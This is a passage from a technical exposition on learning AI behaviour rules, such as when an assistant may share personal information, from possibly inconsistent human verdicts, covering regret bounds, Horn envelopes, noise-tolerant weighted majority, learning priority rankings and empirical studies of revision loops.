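The verdicts $y_t$ don't have to follow any rule. In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved that the best achievable expected regret for a class of Littlestone dimension $d$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}$. The regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of cases only about doubles the total regret.

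The learner must make some of its predictions at random. Suppose the class contains only "permit everything" and "forbid everything". An adversary who can foresee each prediction can make the learner wrong every time, while one of the two rules is right at least half the time. The learner can avoid this by predicting at random after the adversary has fixed the verdict. For a finite class of $N$ rules, a randomized weighted vote gives an explicit bound.

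1. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. For each case, the learner picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight and follows it. It then multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, for some positive number $\eta$.
2. If the learner's chance of a mistake on case $t$ is $p_t$, the total weight shrinks by the factor $1 - p_t(1 - e^{-\eta})$. This is at most $e^{-\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}$.
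3. If the best rule makes $k$ mistakes, its weight ends at $e^{-\eta k}$, and the total weight can't be lower. Comparing the two shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most $k + (\ln N)/\eta + \eta T/8$.
4. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes this bound as small as possible:

$$k + \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests for personal information are emergencies in which {C, H} wrongly forbids sharing, and no other list makes fewer mistakes. The learner then makes at most $30 + 37 = 67$ mistakes on average. In 100,000 requests with the same proportion of emergencies, it makes at most $3{,}000 + 372 = 3{,}372$. The bound on its error rate falls from 6.7% to about 3.4%, but it never falls below 3%, however many requests there are.

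Everyone in that 3% is in the paramedic's position, so a learner can meet the guarantee by copying {C, H} and refusing help in every emergency.

The regret can be smaller when the best rule makes few mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) proves that if the best rule makes $k$ mistakes, the optimal regret is proportional to $\sqrt{kd} + d$. For $k = 30$ and $d = 4$, this expression is about 15, compared with about 63 for $\sqrt{dT}$ after 1,000 cases, although both leave out constant factors.

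Agnostic guarantees also exist for infinite classes of finite dimension. According to *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024), anyone can convert a deterministic learner with a mistake bound of $M$, provided it changes its hypothesis only after mistakes, into an agnostic learner with expected regret of at most

$$\sqrt{TM\log\left(\frac{eT}{M}\right)}.$$

The method runs many copies of the original learner, each updating on a different selection of at most $M$ cases. One of these selections makes its copy predict exactly as the best rule does, and a weighted vote among the copies does almost as well as that copy.

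These bounds help the developer decide how large a class to use. With 30 conditions and a million requests, the bound on regret is about 3,200 for single lists and 4,600 for pairs of lists. If allowing a second list prevents errors in the 3% of requests that are emergencies, the best rule makes 30,000 fewer mistakes, which far outweighs the increase of about 1,300 in the bound. For arbitrary rules, the formula gives a bound of 19 million, which guarantees nothing because there are only a million requests. The developer can therefore allow for the exceptions that people already recognise with only a small increase in the bound, but not for every conceivable exception.

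### The tightest if-then approximation

A learner can look for the closest approximation to the target in a given logical form instead of counting errors. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) studies *Horn rules*. In a Horn rule, one or more conditions either imply a single further condition or can never all hold together. A set of Horn rules permits the cases that break none of them.

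Whether the new target has this form depends on how the developer records the cases. If the recorded features are "no consent", "harm is foreseeable" and "a life is in danger", two Horn rules express it exactly:

- If there is no consent, a life is in danger.
- If harm is foreseeable, a life is in danger.

If the developer instead records "consent" and "no harm is foreseeable", as in the lists so far, no set of Horn rules expresses the target. The standard algorithm for learning Horn rules, which Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published in 1992, may then never stop. Suppose it receives the film as a counterexample to a proposal that permits everything. Only H holds in that case, so the learner adds four rules that would each exclude it: H implies C, H implies N, H implies L, and H never holds. The birthday refutes all of them except "H implies C", which the paramedic's request refutes. The learner's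 proposal then permits everything again, and the oracle can return the film again.

Blum and colleagues' algorithm detects this situation. H is the only condition that the birthday and the paramedic's request share, and it is also the only condition that holds in the film case. Any set of Horn rules that permits both requests must therefore permit the film too. The algorithm records an exception for that exact kind of case and continues. When it finishes, it returns the *Horn envelope*, the strictest set of Horn rules that still permits everything the target permits.

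Let $n$ be the number of features, $e$ the number of rules in the envelope, and $k$ the number of kinds of case that the envelope permits but the target forbids. Blum and colleagues' proof gives a limit of

$$(2n + 1)(e + k)$$

equivalence queries and $(n + 1)(e + k)^2$ membership queries. With 30 features recorded in the convenient way, $e = 2$ and $k = 0$, so the limits are 122 and 124.

With the other way of recording features, the envelope has no rules and permits everything. It is the tightest Horn approximation, but it would permit giving a woman's address to the former partner who harassed her. Blum and colleagues' oracle accepts any proposal with the right envelope, so the learner would succeed with its first proposal, "permit everything". With an ordinary equivalence oracle, the algorithm would learn the exact target, but $k$ is about 403 million and the limit rises to about 25 billion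 equivalence queries.

An envelope can err only by permitting too much, which is usually the more dangerous error for a privacy rule. A developer can instead learn the envelope of the forbidden cases and permit everything outside it, so that any error forbids too much. In the privacy example, this also solves the problem with the recorded features, because two Horn rules describe the forbidden cases exactly: C and H never hold together, and L never holds.

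No efficient method is likely to work for every target. Blum and colleagues prove that learning Horn envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning arbitrary conjunctions of clauses. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time when $k$ is small enough, meaning that the target is already close to a set of Horn rules.

They also tried a modified version of the 1992 algorithm on four language models, BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each. The models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences about a person's period of birth, continent and occupation. Membership queries tested whether a model's choice of pronoun matched a given gender. They replaced the equivalence oracle with random batches of examples and stopped each run after 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries. They ran each setting ten times.

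With 200 queries, five rules appeared in every run for every model. They excluded female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers, and male nurses. The researchers had chosen ten occupations for which earlier tests showed a clear gender bias, so the results mainly confirm that the method can recover known biases in readable form. The runs took 12 to 16 hours on average and ended at a fixed number of queries, so they don't show that the learner had found the whole envelope. Even if it had, the list would omit any behaviour that Horn rules can't express.

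## The assumption that verdicts are consistent

One careless verdict can make the learner discard the target, even when the target is fixed and lies in the developer's class. Under premise 3 of the convergence argument, every verdict agrees with the target, so this cannot happen.

If {C, H} is the target among the sixteen lists, only {H} and {C, H} remain after the address and the birthday. The right verdict on the acquaintance's question about the film is "forbidden", but the person judging the case overlooks the missing consent and answers "permitted". This eliminates {C, H}, and the mistake goes unnoticed because {H} fits all three verdicts. The assistant may now pass on anything harmless about anyone, even without consent. If the next request of this kind gets the correct verdict, {H} is eliminated too and no list is left, because later correct verdicts cannot restore {C, H}.

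The learner that strikes out conditions also ends up with {H}, because it removes C after the false "permitted". If someone mistakenly permits a case in which none of the four conditions holds, the learner removes them all and permits everything from then on. A false "forbidden" does no harm, because the learner changes its list only when people permit something the list forbids.

The developer can protect this learner by demanding more evidence before it removes a condition. Suppose at most $k$ verdicts are false. Whenever people permit a case that the list forbids, the learner puts a mark against each listed condition that failed in that case, and it strikes out a condition only after $k + 1$ marks. A condition in the target gets marks only from false verdicts, so it never gets enough to be at risk. With $n$ conditions, $m$ of which belong, the learner's prediction differs from the verdict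 it receives at most

$$(n - m)(k + 1) + k$$

times. For {C, H} and one false verdict this is 5, compared with 2 when every verdict is true. The developer has to choose $k$ in advance, and if it is too low, the target is again at risk.

### Kinds of error

The harm from false verdicts depends on their pattern as well as their number. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) lists the main ways researchers have modelled a teacher who gives wrong answers.

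Errors may be random, as when a tired judge is equally likely to misjudge any case, or an adversary may place them where they do the most damage. A model may limit the total number of errors or only their share of all verdicts. If up to 10% of 100 verdicts may be false, the first ten could all be false. A stricter model applies the 10% limit after every verdict, which allows only one false verdict among the first ten. Errors can also be one-sided, as when people sometimes forbid too much but never permit too much.

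A *persistent error* is a wrong answer that the teacher repeats whenever it is asked about the same case. In Bshouty's models with persistent errors, a rule can count as correct even if it differs from the target on the cases the teacher got wrong, just as it can for cases the teacher left unanswered. Such a rule could still allow an AI to give a woman's address to the former partner who harassed her, if the teacher got that case wrong.

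Errors can also affect only one of the oracle's two jobs. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) describes a 1997 model by Angluin and her colleagues in which a limited number of membership verdicts may be false but every counterexample is genuine. Later researchers also allowed a limited number of false counterexamples.

If one person thinks of a number up to a million, another can find it with 20 yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. In a well-known puzzle, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions it would take if one or two of the answers could be lies. With one possible lie, asking every question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, takes at most 41 questions.

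A counting argument shows that no method can need fewer than 25. With $q$ questions, each number can produce $q + 1$ patterns of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could come. Patterns for different numbers must differ, so

$$1{,}000{,}000\,(q + 1) \le 2^q,$$

and 25 is the smallest $q$ for which this holds. The gap between 25 and 41 suggests that exact repetition is wasteful, because a new question can check an old answer and narrow the range at the same time. Finding one of 1,024 cut-offs for the probability of harm is the same game. It takes at least 14 questions with one possible lie, compared with 10 without.

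### Asking the same question again

If errors are random and not persistent, the learner can ask again. Tsouros and Stergiou describe a 1991 model by Sakakibara in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and the learner repeats every question until the correct answer is clear enough.

Suppose a single verdict is wrong 15% of the time. A majority of five is wrong when at least three of them are, which has probability

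$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\,0.15^i\,0.85^{5-i} \approx 2.7\%.$$

This error rate may still be too high for a learner that discards rules permanently. Over 100 cases, the chance that every majority is right is only about 7%. With 17 verdicts on each case, that chance rises to 97%, but the developer needs 1,700 verdicts instead of 100.

Repeating a question does not correct persistent errors. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 5% of cases and makes random errors 10% of the time on the rest, so that 14.5% of single verdicts are wrong. Taking the majority of five verdicts reduces this to 5.8%, but no number of repetitions reduces it below 5%. Persistent errors are also hard to spot, because the judge answers those cases the same way every time and so looks most reliable on them. A random error can also become persistent if the judge remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent.

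The same limits apply when a developer uses a language model as the judge. The developer can put one case to the model thousands of times at little cost, which averages out the variation from sampling answers at random. Repetition can't remove an error caused by the model's training or the wording of the case, since both stay the same each time. Rewording the case may expose an error caused by the wording. A second model helps with an error caused by training only if its own training hasn't led to the same mistake.

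Repetition also works poorly when the judge is close to undecided. If each verdict is wrong 45% of the time, the majority verdict of five is still wrong 41% of the time.

### Lowering a rule's weight instead of discarding it

A learner can also use weighted majority to tolerate false verdicts without repeating any question. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that plain majority voting fails once every expert has made a mistake, but weighted majority still works.

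In the simplest version, every rule starts with a weight of 1, and each verdict halves the weight of every rule that contradicts it. The learner predicts the verdict whose supporting rules have more total weight. Suppose there are $N$ rules, including the target, and $k$ false verdicts.

1. The total weight starts at $N$. Whenever the learner's prediction differs from the verdict, rules holding at least half of the total weight lose half of theirs. The total therefore falls to at most three quarters of what it was.
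2. The target loses weight only when a verdict is false, so its weight is never less than $2^{-k}$. The total can't be less than this either.
3. After $T$ wrong predictions, it follows that $2^{-k} \le N(3/4)^T$. Taking logarithms gives

$$T \le \frac{\log_2 N + k}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(\log_2 N + k).$$

For the sixteen lists, this guarantees at most 9 wrong predictions if every verdict is true and at most 12 if one is false. Halving makes at most 4 if every verdict is true, but has no guarantee if one is false. The learner doesn't need to know $k$.

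Here is the run with the mistaken verdict on the film, followed by two correct ones. The weights are those after each verdict.

| Case | Conditions that hold | Verdict given | Weight of {H} | Weight of {C, H} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The former partner asks for the address | C | Forbidden | 1 | 1 |
| The colleagues ask for the birthday | C, H | Permitted | 1 | 1 |
| The acquaintance asks about the film | H | Permitted (false) | 1 | 1/2 |
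| A guest asks how old his host is; the host never agreed to share it | H | Forbidden | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A recruiter needs a phone number that its owner never agreed to share | N, H | Forbidden | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After the last verdict, {C, H} has more weight than any other list. The learner would have refused the guest even right after the false verdict. {H} had the most weight of any single list then, but the lists that forbid such requests had a combined weight of 3.75, compared with its 1.5.

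A smaller penalty reduces the number of mistakes each false verdict can cause. According to *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), multiplying weights by $1 - \varepsilon$ instead of one half brings the factor in front of $k$ close to 2, but the term for the number of rules grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. No deterministic learner can get the factor below 2, though the randomised vote used for agnostic learning can.

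The method can also repair Gold's identification by enumeration, in which one false verdict against the right rule makes the learner skip it forever. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) gives the $i$-th expert on an infinite list a starting weight of $1/(i(i+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1. By the same calculation as before, if the target is $i$-th on the list and $k$ verdicts are false, the learner makes at most $2.41\,(\log_2 i(i+1) + k)$ wrong predictions. In the example where consent lapses after 30 days, the target $R_{30}$ was 31st, so with two false verdicts the bound is 28.

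If 15% of verdicts are false indefinitely, $k$ keeps growing and so does the bound. The right rule, {C, H}, can still gain more weight than {H}. The two rules disagree only on harmless requests without consent. After ten such requests, {H} has at least as much weight as {C, H} only if five or more of the verdicts were false, which has a probability of about 1% when errors are independent. The ten requests can all be different, so this works even if the judge repeats its error each time it sees the same request. It fails if the judge makes the same mistake on all ten.

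### Ranking principles by priority

Two sound principles can conflict, so a developer may want to rank them. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies how to learn a ranking when some of the corrections are false. In the paper's example, an app ranks restaurants and a user objects that the falafel place should come above the sushi place. The mathematics is the same if the items are principles. A counterexample is then a case where two principles conflict and the draft ranking puts the wrong one first.

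In each round, the learner proposes a complete ranking of $n$ items. The oracle either confirms it or names two items that are in the wrong order. Up to $k$ of these counterexamples may be false, and the learner doesn't know $k$, but a confirmation is always true. Alon and colleagues prove that the best possible number of proposals is proportional to

$$n \log n + nk.$$

Without false counterexamples, this is the usual cost of sorting $n$ items by comparing pairs. Each false counterexample adds a cost of order $n$.

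Weighted majority would seem to do better. There are $n!$ rankings, so its bound is $2.41\,(\log_2 n! + k)$, which grows only like $n \log n + k$. But it has the same problem with rankings as halving, since its votes on separate pairs can form a cycle. Suppose three rankings have equal weight:

- privacy, honesty, helpfulness
- honesty, helpfulness, privacy
- helpfulness, privacy, honesty

Two of the three put privacy above honesty, two put honesty above helpfulness, and two put helpfulness above privacy. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle. A draft with these priorities would settle any conflict between two of the principles but not a conflict among all three.

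#### The centroid method

Alon and colleagues avoid cycles by giving each principle a score between 0 and 1 and ranking the principles from highest score to lowest. The $n$ scores together are a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and each of the $n!$ rankings takes up an equal share of the cube's volume. A counterexample such as "privacy should rank above honesty" rules out every point at which honesty scores higher. The learner proposes the ranking given by the centroid (centre of gravity) of the remaining region. This is always a real ranking, because numbers can't form a cycle.

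With three principles, every average score is 1/2 at first, so the learner breaks the tie arbitrarily and proposes the ranking honesty, privacy, helpfulness. Suppose the oracle replies that privacy should rank above honesty. In the remaining half of the cube, the average scores are 2/3 for privacy, 1/2 for helpfulness and 1/3 for honesty, so the learner next proposes privacy, helpfulness, honesty. If helpfulness should come first, one more counterexample leaves only the right ranking.

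The method makes steady progress because of a theorem that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960. If a flat cut divides a convex body, the part containing the centroid has at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%. The learner's proposal comes from the centroid, so each counterexample removes the part that contains it and leaves at most 63% of the volume. If the counterexamples are true, they never remove the target's own share, so ten principles take at most 32 counterexamples.

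#### Why a false counterexample costs so much

When counterexamples can be false, the learner has to lower weights instead of cutting regions away. If it simply halved the weight of everything on the wrong side, the weight would drop suddenly at the cut, and Grünbaum's theorem might no longer apply. Alon and colleagues therefore make the penalty increase gradually. If a counterexample puts item $i$ above item $j$, and $z$ is the score of $j$ minus the score of $i$, the learner multiplies the weight at each point by

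$$e^{-\max(0,\; 1 + \gamma n z)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a large constant. The total weight then falls to at most about 77% in every round.

The penalty also extends slightly into the side that the counterexample favours. Neighbouring items in a ranking usually differ in score by about $1/n$, so the penalty must be steep enough to fade out within a fraction of that distance if true counterexamples are to leave the target's region almost untouched. As a result, if a false counterexample concerns two items whose scores are far apart, the exponent can be of order $n$, and the learner may need on the order of $n$ further rounds to make up for it.

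No method can avoid needing this many counterexamples if every proposal must itself be a ranking. An adversary can arrange the $n$ principles in a circle and link each one to the next, where a link means that the first ranks above the second. Every ranking breaks at least one of these $n$ links, so the adversary can always reply to a proposal by naming a link it breaks. Exactly $n$ rankings break only one link each. Naming a link contradicts only the one of these rankings that breaks it, and that ranking remains possible until the link has been named more than $k$ times. To leave only one of the $n$ rankings, the adversary has to name at least $n - 1$ links $k + 1$ times each.

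For ten principles and 20 false counterexamples, this forces any deterministic learner to receive at least 189 counterexamples. A learner that could propose cyclic priorities would receive at most 100. Choosing the rankings at random doesn't remove the factor of $n$ either. A developer might therefore do better to test drafts that state only pairwise priorities, even if those priorities form cycles, and require a proper ranking only of the final text. In the payroll example too, the best draft to test was one that could never be the final rule.

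A false counterexample adds fewer proposals when a few features determine the ranking. Suppose a principle's priority depends on the seriousness and reversibility of the harms it prevents, and the developer doesn't know how much each feature matters. For $d$ features, Alon and colleagues give a method that needs on the order of $d^2 \log n + dk$ proposals, so each false counterexample adds about $d$ proposals instead of $n$. The method follows a majority only if more than $1 - 1/(d+1)$ of the weight supports it, which is two thirds for two features. Majorities this large can't form a cycle. If they did, some $d + 1$ or fewer of these priorities would be impossible to satisfy together, so every ranking would violate at least one. But fewer than $1/(d+1)$ of the rankings, by weight, violate each of them, so at least one ranking violates none.

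### How often people contradict themselves

These calculations need a realistic error rate. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared every time, much as in the later study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues. They recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second, and reported results for the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

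They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice, so the lowest possible value is 50%. In the second study, three of the repeated comparisons were easy and three divided opinion.

| Repeated comparison | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy comparisons | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
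| First controversial comparison | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial comparison | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial comparison | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second controversial comparison, one patient would gain 20 years of life and the other 10, but the second patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. The first study produced only one comparison that divided people this much, and its stability was 89.7%. According to the paper's summary, people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial comparisons, but the range was about 10% to 14% for the four comparisons that met the paper's own test for controversy.

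Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial comparisons in the second study, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, and 6 seconds over the rest. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found better evidence that people wavered when the decision was close, though the study didn't establish a single cause. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to score every patient. On the controversial comparisons, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (rank correlation 0.54).

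The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the second study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Small samples account for some of the disagreement, since models fitted to answers from a fixed policy agreed only 89% of the time.

If we count a departure from a person's usual answer as an error, an error rate of 15% is therefore close to what these participants showed on hard cases, but far too high for easy ones. Individual stability on controversial comparisons ranged from 50% to 100%, and repeating the question would achieve little for a person near 50%. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no stake in the decisions, so other judges might be more or less consistent.

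Hard cases are also the most informative, because easy cases eliminate few plausible rules. A learner that picks its questions well therefore soon reaches the boundary between "permitted" and "forbidden", where people are least consistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that modeling a person's decisions accurately requires that person's answers to difficult cases.

How much this matters depends on the class of rules. In the search for a cut-off among 1,024, suppose the first five verdicts are reliable, but the last five, which concern cases closer and closer to the boundary, each have a 15% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 56%, but the first five verdicts left only 32 neighbouring cut-offs, so the result is wrong by at most about three percentage points. With the lists, the verdict on a single hard case can determine whether consent matters at all. A developer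 should therefore check a verdict most carefully when a whole condition depends on it.

### Several people treated as one oracle

A developer usually consults more than one person, and may treat their answers as coming from a single judge with a certain error rate. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) describes earlier work that takes this approach, aiming to learn a group's overall preference and treating each member's departures from it as noise. Alon and colleagues suggest that false counterexamples can be read similarly, as occasional disagreements between individual users and a ranking that represents the typical preferences of a population.

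A majority vote can work if the members share a rule and differ only by occasional slips. Asking five people is then better than asking one person five times, because five people are less likely to share a persistent error. But if the members follow different rules, the majority's verdicts may not fit any rule in the class. For example, one judge might require only consent, another only need, and a third only that no harm is foreseeable.

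| Conditions that hold | Judge who uses {C} | Judge who uses {N} | Judge who uses {H} | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, N | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| C, H | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| N, H | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| C | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Each of the four conditions fails in at least one of the first three cases, so only the empty list permits all three, and it would also permit the fourth. These majority verdicts therefore eliminate all 16 lists, even though each judge applied a list correctly every time.

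If the developer instead sends each case to one judge at random, a third of the verdicts on these four cases will go against the majority. These minority verdicts reflect a disagreement about what the rule should be, and counting them as errors settles that disagreement without any argument. When opinion is nearly evenly split, it may also be unclear which side most people favor. In Boerstler and colleagues' second controversial comparison, one patient received 52.9% of the choices, but individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time, so the researchers doubted that this patient was really the preferred one.

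### Finding the cause of a contradiction

When no rule in the class fits all the verdicts, the verdicts alone don't show why. Tsouros and Stergiou call this a "collapse" and attribute it to a target outside the class. They can conclude this only because they assume every answer is correct.

The judge permitted the colleagues' request for a birthday and later forbade the neighbour's, although in both cases only C and H held. The judge may have slipped or changed their mind, or the four conditions may leave something out. Suppose the first verdict came in March and the second in June, and the neighbour wants the date to advertise his shop, so the missing feature might be the purpose of the request.

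The developer can put both requests to the judge again.

| What happened | New verdict on the colleagues | New verdict on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The judge slipped in June | Permitted | Permitted |
| The judge slipped in March | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The judge changed their mind | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The judge responds to an unrecorded feature | Permitted | Forbidden |

The new verdicts may also be slips. If the judge slips 14% of the time, the rate seen in controversial kidney comparisons, the chance that both verdicts are the judge's usual answers is 74%. Having the judge rule on each request five times and taking the majority verdict raises that chance to 96%, provided the judge doesn't repeat remembered answers.

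A slip in March and a change of mind produce the same pair of new verdicts. To tell which happened, the developer can look at other requests from March in which the recipient didn't need the information. If the judge permitted several of these, a slip is unlikely, and the developer should replace all of those verdicts. If the judge forbade them, the verdict on the colleagues was probably a slip, and the other old verdicts can stay.

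If the judge still permits the colleagues' request and forbids the neighbour's, the developer can change one detail at a time. Suppose the colleagues want the birthday for an advertisement instead of a cake. If the judge forbids this too, purpose is probably the missing feature, and the developer can add it to the conditions.

A persistent error would produce the same pattern. In the example of the courier and the journalist, changing the details one by one might show that only the profession affects the verdict, but not whether the judge has a good reason for treating the two differently. It could help to ask the judge for a reason, and whether it applies to anyone else who might publish the information. But somebody then has to decide whether the reason is a good one, and more verdicts from the same judge can't settle that.

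## What happened when such loops were run

Researchers have run revision loops with language models, simulated people and human experts. They have judged success by whether the revised rule fits the cases that prompted the revisions, fits new cases, leads different readers to the same verdict, or stops changing. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a rule that fits every past case can fail on the next one, and different readers can reach the same verdict from a bad rule.

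### A perfect oracle and an imperfect learner

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to meeting the assumptions. A language model has to work out a regular expression, a pattern that accepts some strings of characters and rejects the rest. For example, `(ab|ac)*` accepts any string made up of the blocks "ab" and "ac". The target is fixed, and the model can write it in the notation it is given. A program compares each proposal with the target and either confirms that the two are equivalent or returns strings on which they differ. The first four premises of the convergence argument therefore hold.

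The hardest patterns have repetitions nested inside repetitions. The table shows how often the model found exactly the right pattern in the hardest group from each of two datasets. The second dataset uses a richer notation that is closer to practical use.

| What the model received | Simple patterns | Extended patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen examples | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 23.8% | 68.5% |
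| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

Counterexamples alone account for more than half of the gain in both columns, even though the first condition allowed up to 3,000 random examples.

These counterexamples were unusually informative because Liu and colleagues grouped strings that the target treats alike and that the proposal gets wrong in the same way, so that `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings. In a smaller comparison on simple patterns with three levels of nesting, these "clustered" counterexamples raised the success rate from 52.4% to 76.2%. A tester of the privacy rules could do something similar by reporting that the draft wrongly permits every request from someone who has harassed the person concerned. But the tester would be generalising from a few cases, whereas the program can prove that its verdict holds for the whole cluster.

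With reflection, the model gives a short reason for each proposal. In the next round, it sees that reason beside the new counterexamples and must explain what went wrong. Repair checks each proposal. If the pattern is invalid or gets an earlier example wrong, the model sees its errors and tries again, up to three times.

The loop includes a repair step because language models can propose patterns that contradict examples they have already been given. Such proposals violate the condition on the learner in premise 5, which the halving algorithm and the other methods described earlier satisfy automatically. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they did test the loop without the repair step. Success on simple patterns fell from 85.7% to 66.7% at two levels of nesting and from 76.2% to 66.7% at three. On the extended patterns, removing the step made little or no difference.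 Each of these figures comes from about 20 runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

The model probably had enough information. A finite automaton with at most nine states can recognise each target, so Angluin's L* would identify any of them with at most nine proposals, though it also uses membership queries. The language model had up to 12 rounds, with as many as 250 counterexamples added in each, and still failed on most of the hardest simple patterns. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 with a very high reasoning setting, solved 85.7% of them. So the outcome can depend heavily on the reviser, even with a perfect oracle.

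### Simulated people who break the assumptions

There is no ready-made program for checking a person's moral preferences. In a 2024 study, Keswani and colleagues simulated people and violated the assumptions one at a time to see what happened. Each simulated person chose between pairs of cases described only by numerical features. In the basic version, the person gave each feature a fixed weight and preferred the case with the higher total. The learner tried to recover the weights of 3 to 15 features from 5 to 50 choices. The researchers simulated 50 people in each setting and measured how well the learner predicted their choices on 1,000 new pairs.

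The learner picked its questions in one of three ways. It asked about random pairs, the pair that was hardest for its current model to separate, or the pair whose answer was expected to be most informative under a Bayesian model. When every assumption held, the second and third methods both beat random questions.

| What the simulated person did | When chosen questions beat random ones | When they did not |
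|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences partway through | With 5 features, using the Bayesian method | With 10 features, in many cases where the change came after 20 or 30 questions |
| Used a rule outside the learner's class | When few features interacted or few were missing | When many interacted or were missing, or when the person used a decision tree on few features |
| Made random errors, mostly on close choices | With the Bayesian method, even when errors were common | With the hardest-pair method, when errors were common |
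| Used slightly different weights for each question | At most when the differences were very small | At almost every level of variation tested |

After preferences changed, questions the learner chose could do worse than random ones, because the learner had based them on answers that no longer applied. For example, suppose a learner has narrowed the cut-off for the probability of harm to between 30% and 31%, and the judge then moves it to 60%. Questions about cases between 30% and 31% would show only that the cut-off is now higher, while random questions would soon include some near 60%.

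The learner also recovered better from smaller changes. It recovered well when simulated people went from using every feature to using only the four most important, and worst when they switched to entirely new weights. Even then, with 5 features, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within 20 questions of the change, on average.

When the person's rule lay outside the class, choosing questions well could not make up for it. For example, someone who used a decision tree to allocate organs might care whether a patient was over 50 but not about the exact age, and no set of fixed weights can express this. In such cases, the Bayesian method did only marginally better than random questions, and only when there were many features. If the person relied on a feature that the learner couldn't see, every method became less accurate, and choosing the questions gave less of an advantage.

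The last two rows of the table both describe inconsistent people, but with very different consequences. In the first, the person has stable weights and slips when two cases are nearly equal. In the second, the weights vary from one question to the next. Boerstler and colleagues found signs of both in real people. A developer would need to know which kind dominates before paying for a system that picks its own questions.

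Except in a variant where the noise faded as the person answered more questions, the simulations broke only one assumption at a time. Real judges may break several at once. A direct test would give some people chosen questions and others random ones. Keswani and colleagues call for such a test but expect it to be expensive. Their later kidney study used real people, but it doesn't settle whether choosing the questions helps.

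### Experts who correct errors one at a time

Long before language models, some builders of expert systems had human experts revise the rules. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed *ripple-down rules* in the late 1980s, after maintaining a medical system that interpreted thyroid tests. When a system using ripple-down rules makes an error, the expert adds an exception to the rule responsible without changing the rule itself.

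Suppose the system's only rule is "share if the person consented", and it has stored the courier's request as the case that prompted the rule. It then gives the wrong verdict on the former partner's request. The expert compares the two requests and picks a feature that only the second has, such as foreseeable harm. The system adds an exception for that feature and checks the exception only when the original rule applies. The courier's request lacks the feature, so its verdict can't change.

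The expert only has to say what distinguishes two cases. Part of premise 5 also holds automatically, because a correction can never undo the verdict on the stored case. But other past cases may share the chosen feature, and their verdicts can change without anyone noticing. Exceptions can have exceptions, so the system can eventually fit any consistent set of verdicts on cases that the expert can tell apart. That makes premise 2 easy to satisfy, but it doesn't show that the system will judge new cases correctly. The practical measure of such a system is how often experts still have to correct it after years of use.

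GenEth, which Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described in 2014, applied a similar idea to ethics. An ethicist describes two possible actions in a case by how much each satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, then says which action is better. GenEth looks for a principle that reproduces all the verdicts so far. The principle consists of alternative lists of conditions on how much better or worse one action must be than the other on each duty.

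If two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts, no principle can reproduce both. GenEth treats this as a sign that the description leaves out a duty or measures one too coarsely. That is right for the courier and the journalist if the difference between them matters, but wrong if the ethicist made a mistake. The Andersons tested the resulting principles by comparing their verdicts with those of other ethicists. This measures agreement with experts, which can't show that a principle is correct unless the experts are right.

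### Revising principles for coding agents

With ripple-down rules and GenEth, a program applies the finished rule mechanically, but a language model has to interpret a written principle and may fail to apply it at all. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI coding agents, which often wrote programs that worked but had security flaws. When the researchers showed the agents the failing security tests, the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws.

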